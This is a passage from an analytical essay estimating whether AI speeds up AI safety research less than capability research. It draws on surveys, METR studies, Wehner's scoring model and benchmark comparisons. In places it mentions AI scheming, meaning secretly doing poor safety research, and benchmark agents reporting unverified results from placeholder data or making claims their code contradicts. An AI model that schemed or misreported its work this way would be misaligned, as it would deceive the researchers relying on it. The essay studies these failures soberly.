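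Barely useful code is harder to adjust for. The model accounts for the lower value of extra code, but it assumes that researchers stop producing it once their time would be better spent elsewhere. Someone who enjoys building things with an agent may keep going well past that point. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone. He notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

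If AI also made the rest of research 1.3x faster, value uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. There is some evidence that AI can help with decisions as well as code. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher's session had gone off course, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. This suggests that Claude could sometimes save researchers time, but it doesn't show that Claude's judgement is better than theirs, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly.

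### A lower share of coding in safety research

Kwa's calculation is for Anthropic's contributors as a whole. This table shows how the result would change for safety researchers if they spent a smaller share of their time coding, assuming that their code output also rose 8x and that capability researchers spent half their time coding.

| Safety researchers' share of coding before AI | Their value uplift | Speedup ratio |
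|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.83x | 1.00 |
| 40% | 2.30x | 1.23 |
| 20% | 1.52x | 1.87 |
| 10% | 1.23x | 2.30 |

An interpretability researcher may be close to the top row and someone writing threat models close to the bottom one. The middle rows also depend little on the Cobb-Douglas assumption. Varying $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 2 changes the safety researchers' uplift by less than 5%.

As in the earlier example of the engineer and the safety researcher, the ratio is the increase in code raised to the power of the difference between the two coding shares. Verbose code therefore makes the fields look further apart than they are. If verbosity inflates both teams' output by 1.83x, correcting for it lowers the ratio in the third row from 1.87 to 1.56. If AI also makes everything except coding 1.3x faster in both fields, the uncorrected ratio falls from 1.87 to 1.72, because safety researchers do more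 of that other work.

Better time logs would matter more than a better production function. Suppose the software records forty hours of a safety researcher's week, sixteen of them coding, but misses ten more hours of thinking away from her desk. Her coding share is then 32%, not 40%, and her value uplift is 1.95x, not 2.30x. Also, $\beta$ is the coding share before AI, when few companies tracked it. Under Cobb-Douglas the share doesn't change, so a company could measure it now, but with a $\sigma$ of 0.5, a share that was 50% before AI would have fallen to 17%.

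The assumption that code output rose equally in both fields also needs checking. Safety researchers write many short scripts, which agents produce easily, so their output could have risen more than 8x. It could also have risen less if they have to read every line before they trust a result. If a safety team had a coding share of 40% and its merged code had only tripled, its value uplift would be about 1.55x (1.43x to 1.68x for $\sigma$ from 2 to 0.5). Anthropic could calculate each team's code output from the records behind its 8x figure.

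### Why the company's pace has risen less

A researcher uplift above 2x may seem to contradict Anthropic's statements. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress, and that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

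Kwa thinks the two estimates probably measure different things. With the compute exponent described earlier, a 2.83x uplift for researchers raises the company's overall pace by a factor of only 1.77, and doubling that pace would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5x. Anthropic had not published the method behind its April statement, so outsiders could not check whether this distinction explains the whole gap between the estimates.

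The company's private assessment was less definite than its public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below 2 in the unpublished version of the August report. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version.

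METR's own assessment in November used benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. The Indian Express quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

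That is close to the 1.77x from Kwa's model, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Kwa's figure compares spring 2026 with the years before coding agents. METR's compares the year to October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI already gave some help. METR's result also depends on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range from 1.1x to 2.9x, and 1.4x when the analysis includes models from other companies.

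A benchmark index measures how fast models improve at well-defined tasks, so it is evidence only about the capability half of the speedup ratio.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors. That concern applies much less to safety research, so the company could publish time savings and code output for its safety teams even if it withheld the capability figures or showed them only to an outside evaluator.

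## Surveys of researchers

A survey can cover work that doesn't appear in company records, such as thinking through a threat model, and it is cheap enough to repeat every few months. But the result depends heavily on how the questions are worded and who answers them.

### METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would take without AI, and the median answer was 3x. Three other questions were about value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and their median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

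One value question asks how many months respondents would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work" to last month's. Another asks how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The last asks for a fraction of value, which METR intended to be roughly the reciprocal of the number of months, so someone who would have needed two months should answer about one half.

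METR expected the fractions and the months to agree, but they differed noticeably, perhaps because of diminishing returns. Without AI, a researcher might produce 60% of last month's value in a month but need more than another 20 days to produce the rest. METR also expected the number of copies to exceed the number of months, since two people lose time coordinating, but the answers didn't clearly show this. Respondents may not distinguish the questions as finely as METR does.

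METR asked one of the value questions about three dates, and the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that programmers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at the time, although AI was slowing them down. If respondents overstated their 2026 gains by the same factor as those programmers, the true 2026 figure would be about 1.3x. This estimate is rough because the two groups do different work and AI has improved since the trial.

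The sample is also far from random. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. Suppose AI makes half of all technical workers 1.2x as productive and the other half 3x, and the second group is three times as likely to reply. The geometric mean would be 2.4x among respondents, compared with 1.9x among all technical workers.

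Seven people answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR looked at each of them in detail. It could see public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubts agents can do. One did seem to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR suspects that this increased speed or quantity more than value. It had too little information about the other two. Seven people barely affect the median of 349 people's answers, but in a safety team of ten, one person who answers 10x instead of 2x raises the geometric mean by 17%.

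### Why METR's own staff reported the least

METR's staff reported lower value gains than any other subgroup. METR offers four possible explanations:

- They know that people overestimate how much AI helps, so they lower their answers to something closer to the truth.
- They know this but correct too much.
- They do a different mix of tasks.
- They are less able to shift their work towards tasks where AI adds a lot of value.

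METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Another possibility is that the samples differed, because METR's staff were far more likely to respond than outsiders. The outsiders who replied may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI, while the METR group included more people with ordinary experiences.

METR's technical staff build evaluations, which is safety research, so their low answers may be evidence that AI helps with evaluations less than with other technical work. That holds if their answers are lower because they do different tasks or can't shift their work as easily, but not if they are only more cautious or more likely to reply. A future survey could test the effect of caution by showing a random half of respondents the results of METR's first trial before they answer.

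METR's published results don't separate safety researchers from other researchers. METR compares respondents by how much they use AI, how long they have used it, which tools they use and where they work, but the people it calls "researchers" could work on safety or something else. Respondents also described their work and how they divide their time, so METR might be able to classify some of them.

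### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. That is about 16% of all their work, so if this extra work had no value, the 1.5x increase in output would be worth only 1.26x.

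Anthropic reports that by March 2026, the median respondent among 130 members of its research teams reported producing about 4x as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. In the model's system card, Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought or different in kind.

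In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt objects that Anthropic hasn't published the question, so it is unclear which kind of uplift the staff were estimating. He guesses, with low confidence, that the labour speedup is about 1.55x, and he thinks well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5x than 4x. He calculates that making everyone about 5x faster would double the pace of AI progress, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies that this would take a speedup of roughly 40x. The two estimates could be compatible if a 4x answer in the poll corresponds to a much smaller gain in research labour.

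Anthropic hasn't published either result by team. It could do so for the 2025 survey, because the questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, asks for each person's team and whether their role is mainly research or engineering. The only published comparison between teams covers what they used Claude Code for. The pre-training team mostly used it to build new features (54.6% of its use), and much of that was running extra experiments. The alignment and safety team did more front-end development than any other team (7.5%), often to display its data.

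The 2025 questionnaire would work less well now because its highest option for productivity was more than 100% extra work in the same time. Only 14% of respondents chose it in 2025, but if most researchers now think they produce 4x as much, nearly everyone in both fields would choose it and the survey would no longer show any difference between the fields. Respondents also had to give their names, which may have encouraged employees of an AI company to exaggerate.

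### METR's criticism of a smaller survey

Anthropic had relied on an even smaller survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the survey too weak to support that conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence.

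Sixteen employees took part in the survey. The main question was whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as those who put it at 49%. According to its opening line, the survey would help Anthropic rule a capability level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thinks this framing could have led respondents to understate what the model could do.

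Five of the sixteen initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR considered it a significant problem that this person was counted as a "no". METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "below 1%" or a free choice of percentage.

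The same staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x. If only one person answered 700%, the mean without that answer would be about 2.2x. If a company compared a small safety team with a small capability team this way, one very high answer could create an apparent gap between the fields.

### When the research changes but the AI doesn't

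An interpretability researcher's two public estimates show how much an answer can depend on the researcher's current project. The researcher was working on parameter decomposition, which tries to break a model's weights into simpler parts. At first, this meant coding small variations of an algorithm, testing many settings in runs of under an hour, and comparing fairly concrete scores. The researcher thought that 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools could make this work 3–5x faster than it had been a year earlier, even if AI models stopped improving.

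Two months later, the estimated speedup for the same research agenda was 1.5–2x. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs took more than three hours and the scores were harder to interpret. More of the work was now thinking carefully about which variant to try. The researcher still stood by the earlier estimate of 3–5x for the earlier work.

Both figures are one person's forecasts, so they are weak evidence about how much AI speeds up interpretability. But the estimate fell by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3 even though the field stayed the same. Capability researchers also move from small models to large ones, so if a survey sampled the two fields at different stages, readers could mistake an effect of the stage for a difference between the fields.

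### A questionnaire for both fields

METR's respondents complained of survey fatigue, so a questionnaire for comparing the fields should be short. This one has nine questions.

| Question | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 1. What was your main project last month, and did it use small test models, full-size models or neither? | Field and stage of the work |
| 2. How many hours did you spend on coding, analysis, conceptual work and everything else? | Task mix |
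| 3. How many of those hours went on checking or correcting AI's work? | Cost of checking and rework |
| 4. Choose a piece of work you finished before you used AI. How long did it take, and how long would it take now, to the same standard? | Uplift on old tasks |
| 5. How long would last month's work have taken without AI? | Uplift on new tasks |
| 6. How long would you have needed without AI to produce equally valuable work? | Value uplift |
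| 7. What share of last month's work would you not have done without AI? | Work that may inflate question 5 |
| 8. What are the lowest and highest answers to question 6 that you would find believable? | Uncertainty |
| 9. Read this description of a colleague's week with AI. How long would equally valuable work have taken without it? | Differences in how the two groups judge the same case |

Both groups should get the same form, with a neutral title and no mention of the comparison. They should enter numbers instead of choosing from ranges. If the company wants to clarify answers, it should contact a random sample of respondents, including people whose answers look unsurprising. Greenblatt would prefer an outside organisation to run such surveys. This would also make it easier to promise anonymity.

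He would also rather survey people who understand the different meanings of uplift than get an unbiased sample. That makes sense for a single company-wide figure, but it could bias a comparison if most of those people work in safety. METR recommends asking managers, who may judge their teams' gains more objectively. Managers who oversee both kinds of work and researchers who have recently done both may be the most useful respondents for the speedup ratio, because someone who exaggerates both speedups by the same factor still gives the right ratio.

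The sixteen answers about Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3x to 8x, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 in the logarithm of the speedup. As a rough estimate, a survey would then need about 24 people in each field to reliably detect a ratio of 1.5 between the two fields' speedups, and about 79 to detect a ratio of 1.25. If 25 of the 130 people in Anthropic's March poll worked on safety, and the poll recorded their teams, its answers were already enough to detect a ratio of about 1.4.

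A company could also check the answers against what people would give up to keep AI. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep it for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the value of their employees' work. METR suggests asking employers instead, or taking away some respondents' access for a month so that their answers have consequences.

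### Which biases cancel

A shared bias cancels out of the speedup ratio only if all respondents' reported speedups differ from their true speedups by the same factor. For example, if capability work takes 40% as long with AI and safety work takes 60% as long, the true speedups are 2.5x and 1.67x, and the true ratio is 1.5.

| How people answer | Capability | Safety | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
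| Accurately | 2.5x | 1.67x | 1.5 |
| Everyone reports 1.5 times the true speedup | 3.75x | 2.5x | 1.5 |
| Everyone overstates the time saved by 20 percentage points | 5x | 2.5x | 2.0 |
| Everyone adds 1 to the true speedup | 3.5x | 2.67x | 1.3 |
| The highest option is 2x | 2x | 1.67x | 1.2 |
| Only capability researchers report 1.5 times the true speedup | 3.75x | 1.67x | 2.25 |
| Only safety researchers report 1.5 times the true speedup | 2.5x | 2.5x | 1.0 |

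If researchers in both fields overstate the time AI saves them by the same number of percentage points, the gap between the fields' speedups looks larger than it is, because those points are a larger share of the remaining time in the field AI helps more. An analyst therefore needs to know what form the exaggeration takes, even if it is equal in both fields.

Several biases probably differ between the fields. Safety researchers may overstate their speedup because they miss more errors, which would make the ratio too low. They may also be more familiar with METR's trials and more cautious in their answers, which would make the ratio too high. The stage of each project could bias the ratio in either direction, but analysts could use question 1 to compare work at the same stage.

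Question 9 helps correct for differences in caution between the two groups. If capability researchers give the colleague's week a median of 3x and safety researchers give it 2x, the capability group rates identical work 1.5 times as high. Dividing the measured ratio of 2.25 by 1.5 recovers the true ratio in the example. The correction doesn't work for errors that safety researchers never notice in their own work, so a company would also need experts to recheck a sample of the results.

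## Expert estimates by research area

Surveys ask researchers how much AI has helped with their own work, but experts can also forecast how much it will help whole areas of research, including areas where nobody has measured a speedup. Most of these forecasts treat AI R&D as a single area. In 2025, for instance, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold before 2029. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. The question defined progress as growth in effective compute, which combines more computing power with better algorithms, so the answers don't cover safety research.

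In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner makes separate estimates for ten areas of research, asking in which order they will reach a 10x speedup, meaning that a field makes ten years' progress in one. He thinks his conclusions would be roughly the same for any factor between 2x and 30x.

### A scoring model with seven factors

Wehner scores each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI should find easier to speed up. He skimmed papers from each area and read AI-written reports on its daily work, then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for their own ratings. His judgement makes up five eighths of each score and the models' ratings the rest. An area's result is the weighted average

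$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k x_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $x_k$ is its score on factor $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight Wehner gives that factor.

| Safety area | Result | Capability area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding | 7.35 |
| AI control (safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to evade them) | 5.78 | Training and inference efficiency | 7.09 |
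| Interpretability | 5.53 | Data generation and curation | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors) | 4.76 | Post-training methods | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

Wehner concludes that most areas of capability research will reach 10x before safety research does. The exception is pre-training, which scores below three of the safety areas because it needs so much computing power, though still above the safety average.

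These results are not speedups, and dividing one average by the other doesn't give a speedup ratio. They only predict an order.

### What the result depends on

The weights add up to 8.6, so the gap of 1.24 between the two averages corresponds to a weighted total of 10.7 points. The next table breaks down this total.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capability average | Points in favour of capability |
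|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | 10.2 |
| Little dependence on compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −9.1 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | 3.2 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | 0.1 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | 2.6 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | 3.0 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | 0.7 |

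The feedback and compute factors nearly cancel each other out. Without the feedback factor, the gap between the averages would shrink from 1.24 to 0.08. Raising the compute weight from 2.5 (29% of the total weight in Wehner's version) to about 5.4 (47%) would close the gap, and any higher weight would put safety research ahead. Someone who thinks computing power is the main limit on AI progress could reasonably choose such a weight.

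The scheming factor matters less. A scheming AI secretly pursues its own goals and might deliberately do poor safety research. One commenter objected that models will either scheme or not, so a forecast should treat the two cases separately. Wehner replied that he had halved the factor's weight because he was unsure. Capability research stays ahead whether the factor is removed (a gap of 0.94) or given its full weight (1.51).

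A weighted average also lets a high score on one factor offset low scores on all the others. Alignment theory scores 10 for not needing compute, which accounts for 72% of its average, and at most 3 on every other factor. Low compute needs don't help much if AI can't produce good theory. A weighted geometric mean, which penalises very low scores, would reduce alignment theory's score from 4.04 to 2.67 and widen the gap between the two fields to about 1.56.

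### Why capability research might speed up first

In Wehner's model, AI speeds up capability research more than alignment research mainly because capability research gets clearer feedback. Companies can check capability research against benchmarks and, eventually, their revenue. They can also try again after a failure, whereas a serious alignment failure might not allow a second attempt. Developers can use clear feedback both to train AI to do the research and to check its output. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that, without such feedback, automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no model is scheming.

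Carlsmith's grades of research are based on the same concern, but in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he points out that evaluation problems also slow the automation of capability research and other valuable work, so companies will put a lot of effort into solving them. He adds that the solutions may come too late.

Feedback in capability research could also get worse. A commenter on Wehner's post argued that once AI does week-long tasks well, testing whether a new version is better will take weeks, unless researchers find a quicker substitute. This wouldn't affect efficiency work, where the model's ability stays the same, or pre-training, where prediction error is already a good substitute. If the feedback scores of the other three capability areas fell to 4 (an invented figure), the gap in Wehner's model would drop from 1.24 to 0.72.

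Another commenter noted that Wehner assumes capability research needs less taste and creativity than safety research. His five capability areas all improve current language models, and none resembles the invention of the transformer, the design those models are based on. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if progress came from a different kind of AI. If capability research needed as much insight as safety research, the gap would be 0.86.

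The order matters most if AI progress is fast. *Why I don't believe superalignment will work* argues that AI would have to become good at alignment research long before it becomes dangerous, and that this is unlikely. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, disputes the related assumption that alignment research will become more productive as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters infer from that assumption that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the limit is something other than intelligence, such as the time experts need to check results, better models won't remove it.

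### Why safety research might speed up first

The best argument on this side is that safety research depends less on computing power. Wehner asks about a field's progress, not how fast its researchers work, so the labour exponents discussed earlier apply. With an exponent of 0.55, capability researchers would need a labour speedup of $10^{1/0.55}$, or about 66x, for their field to progress 10x as fast with the same compute. With the invented safety exponent of 0.8, safety researchers would need only about 18x. So even if AI sped up individual capability researchers three times as much as safety researchers, safety research would still reach 10x first.

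Wen and colleagues support part of this argument. They write that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. But this shortage doesn't prove that AI can fill the gap. Wen and colleagues had their agents work on a problem with a clear score, and a team with many untested ideas may still lack people who can tell which results to believe.

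Experts also disagree about how soon compute will limit capability research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there is a good chance compute won't slow a rapid, software-driven acceleration until its late stages. Wehner himself notes that extra labour could help researchers design better experiments to get more from the same chips. Safety research may also depend more on compute as agents take it over, since the agents run on chips too.

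A company could also leave the advantage unused. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* argues that companies will probably assign AI the way they assign people, mostly to capability research, because competitors will still be close behind. One commenter replied that giving alignment even a constant 5% share might be enough, since the AI doing that research would improve as the problems got harder. This dispute is mainly about how much safety research gets done, not how much AI speeds up that research. Wehner's incentive factor mixes the two to some extent, because a company that cares more about a field will also build better tools for it.

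### Mathematics and conceptual reasoning

AI's progress in mathematics might favour safety even if its progress in coding favours capability. *Math Capabilities Could Be Differentially Good For Alignment* (2026) argues that capability research needs only fairly basic mathematics, because it advances mostly through scaling and trial and error, with developers keeping whatever works. A safety method has to work every time, including in untested situations, which often requires theory. Agent foundations, which tries to prove general results about how agents behave, depends almost entirely on mathematics. If AI became superhuman at mathematics before it could automate AI R&D, theory would speed up more than engineering for a time.

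AI is quickly gaining mathematical ability. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, according to *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). In July an AI model resolved a problem open since 1939, and the proof had passed verification by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

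Both of these problems already had precise statements, which most alignment problems lack. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) considers this lack the main bottleneck. For example, before anyone can prove that a training method prevents deception, somebody has to define deception precisely and show that the definition captures the real concern. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, but to speed up this kind of formalisation only about 2x, with no sudden change for 18 months.

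Suppose a theorist spends half her time formalising problems and half proving things. If AI makes proofs 100x faster and formalisation 2x faster, her overall speedup is

$$\frac{1}{0.5/2 + 0.5/100} \approx 3.9$$

To reach Wehner's 10x, she would have to formalise problems about 5.3 times as fast.

Better proofs could help with that too. Theorists often discover that a definition is wrong by working out its consequences, which AI could do in minutes. *Math Capabilities Could Be Differentially Good For Alignment* says that safety mathematics may be too poorly formalised for current models, but that existing fields such as statistics and logic are probably enough to express the problems. Africa also guessed, based on benchmark scores, that AI would automate well-scoped theory 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. The results of May and July make that delay seem less likely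 for proofs, but provide little evidence about formalisation.

A large gain in alignment theory would help only part of alignment research. If AI's mathematical ability raised alignment theory's score for insight to 6 and for feedback to 7, its result in Wehner's model would rise from 4.04 to 6.46, above all but two capability areas. The gap between the averages for alignment and capability research would shrink only to 0.76. Some of the theory would also help capability researchers, since understanding how neural networks learn could suggest better ways to train them.

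Wehner also suggests accelerating abilities that may be especially useful for safety, such as philosophical thinking, forecasting and threat modelling. But a model that reasons better about questions without an answer key would help both alignment and capability research. Asking models to think step by step, for example, inspired training methods that improved AI generally, though it had looked like a simple way to get better answers to existing questions. Better reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model is trustworthy, which it has to be before anyone can safely rely on its conceptual research.

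### How to test the estimates

Wehner spent about a week on the model and calls its conclusions highly uncertain. The AI models' ratings are a weak check on his own, because the models probably learned from some of the same arguments. He also conducted one pilot interview, which led him to conclude that interviewers should ask about a recent project and avoid abstract scales, such as rating data availability from 1 to 10. His own scores use that kind of scale, so it makes sense to treat them as hypotheses to test by measurement.

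| Hypothesis | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor feedback holds back safety research | Safety speedups rise to the capability level when researchers get a reliable scoring program | They stay low even with the program |
| Lack of compute holds back capability research | With more agents and the same compute, safety teams' output rises much more than capability teams' | Both teams' output rises equally |
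| Mathematical AI favours safety | Theorists reach definitions that experts accept much sooner, and safety teams use the results | AI proves many theorems, but the definitions take as long as before |
| Conceptual reasoning favours safety | Training it improves AI's help with safety projects more than with capability projects | It helps both equally |

The first test could use matched tasks, some of which would come from the safety research benchmarks Wehner recommends building. For the compute test, a company could vary how many agents each team gets for a month while keeping the team's total computing budget, including the agents' use, fixed.

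Researchers could also measure speedups in all ten areas and compare the ranking with the forecasts. Wehner's full model ranks agent scaffolding first and alignment theory last. His compute scores alone rank alignment theory first and pre-training last. The two rankings have a correlation of −0.43, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With ten areas, a measured ranking would need a correlation of about 0.65 with either forecast for the match to be unlikely to arise by chance. Alignment theory would be the most informative area to measure, since one forecast ranks it first and the other ranks it last.

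## Bias toward work that can be checked automatically

Wehner expects clear feedback to speed up capability research, and the same feedback makes that speedup easy to measure. A program can score a faster training script in minutes, while an expert may need hours to judge a threat model, so most studies measure work that a program can score. The error from measuring only the easily scored parts of the work is called streetlight bias, after an old joke about a man who loses his keys in a dark park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

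### How equal scores can hide a gap

Suppose that, before AI, checkable work takes up 85% of capability researchers' time and 60% of safety researchers' time. In both fields, AI makes checkable work 10x faster and everything else 1.1x faster. If $p$ is the checkable share of time before AI, $s$ the speedup on checkable work and $u$ the speedup on the rest, the field's speedup on its old tasks is

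$$S = \frac{1}{p/s + (1-p)/u}$$

This gives 4.5x for capability research and 2.4x for safety research, a speedup ratio of 1.9. A suite of checkable tasks would show 10x in both fields, a ratio of 1. It would overstate the speedup by a factor of 4.2 for safety research and 2.2 for capability research.

The error grows as AI improves at checkable work. If a later model made that work 100x faster and everything else still went 1.1x faster, the true ratio would be about 2.6, but the suite would still show 1.

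### Tasks, parts of tasks and projects

Streetlight bias can enter when researchers choose tasks for a suite. METR notes that benchmarks may cover only a narrow slice of tasks that take few resources to evaluate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists 15 well-known evaluations and demonstrations of AI doing AI research, 12 of which use automatic scoring. According to the paper, nobody knows how much of frontier AI development consists of open-ended research rather than improving a well-specified score. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted evaluations of research agents by the strongest claim each could support. Most could show only that an agent completed a defined task correctly, and none could show that it had made a scientific contribution.

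Bias can also enter when a score covers only part of a task. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that Zhang and colleagues review, one Claude agent wrote programs that ran properly on 92% of the tasks but succeeded at only 32%. Cutting research into checkable steps can have a similar effect. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26% of the steps but less than 5% of the complete problems. Both results are old, but a newer agent's score could depend just as heavily on what the benchmark counts as success.

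Finally, researchers choose which projects to report. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. We can't calculate an overall speedup from that without knowing how many other projects the researchers tried with the model and how those went. For example, if AI makes four of ten equally long projects 5x faster and doesn't help with the other six, the overall speedup is about 1.5x, but a company that reports only the four successes will report 5x. Projects without a score are especially easy to leave out because there is no number to announce. Agents could make this problem easier to fix. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents' logs record every failed idea by default, whereas researchers usually publish only what worked.

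### Code that passes its tests

The best evidence that automatic scores overstate usable work comes from software. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports how Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on 18 tasks from two projects in METR's first trial. Its code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes. Even the four attempts that passed the programmers' tests did not include adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting.

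METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the four attempts that passed. The jobs had taken the original programmers an average of 1.3 hours, so using the agent's code could make someone at most about 3x faster, even if instructing the agent took no time. Over all 15 attempts, repairs would take an average of 42 minutes, which lowers the maximum to about 1.9x. These are rough estimates, and METR's reviewers had not written the original code. METR had also selected jobs with good tests, and those jobs may have been more clearly specified than usual.

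METR (2026) later ran a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers' approval rate for the AI pull requests was 24 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests. They rejected some of it for poor style, and some because it broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

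The models had one attempt each and couldn't respond to the reviews, as a human programmer normally would, so this result doesn't show that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different now. The automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the approval rate, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference mostly disappears when the analysis includes only the best model at each date.

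Repairs also change the comparison between fields. Suppose half of all checkable work done with AI needs repairs, and each repair takes a third of the time the task would have taken by hand. A ten-hour task then takes one hour plus an average of 1.7 hours of repairs, so the speedup is 3.75x rather than 10x. If we use 3.75x for checkable work in both fields, the overall speedups in the example fall to 2.8x and 1.9x, and the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4. An analyst who accounted for uncheckable work but trusted the automatic scores would overstate the gap between the fields.

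The repairs that code needs may also differ between the fields. Poor documentation is a serious fault in training code that hundreds of people will use, but it matters less in a script for one interpretability experiment. That script might instead pass its tests while measuring the wrong thing, which could take much longer to find and fix.

### Comparisons on research tasks

No study of research tasks appears to use METR's design, but several compare an automatic or superficial score with a stricter standard. AstaBench, which Zhang and colleagues review, checks agents' reports against their code and other files. In 16% of the judgements, the report seemed to meet a requirement but the code or files contradicted it. In eight of ten tasks from MLR-Bench, another benchmark, a coding agent reported unverified results based on synthetic or placeholder data. Someone scoring only the reports could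 have counted that work as finished.

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to propose 15 unpublished follow-ups to papers, mostly their own, and to specify what each would need to succeed. Nine agents then attempted each follow-up. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 84% of the individual requirements specific to the research question, but none of the 135 submissions met all of them. Four of Astra's 15 submissions met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success.

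Not all of these failures were scientific. While 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, 128 lacked required files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments. GPT-6 Astra also judged the submissions against the scientists' requirements, so the scores are not equivalent to human review. The study doesn't show how long a scientist would need to complete the missing work, so its scores don't measure speedup.

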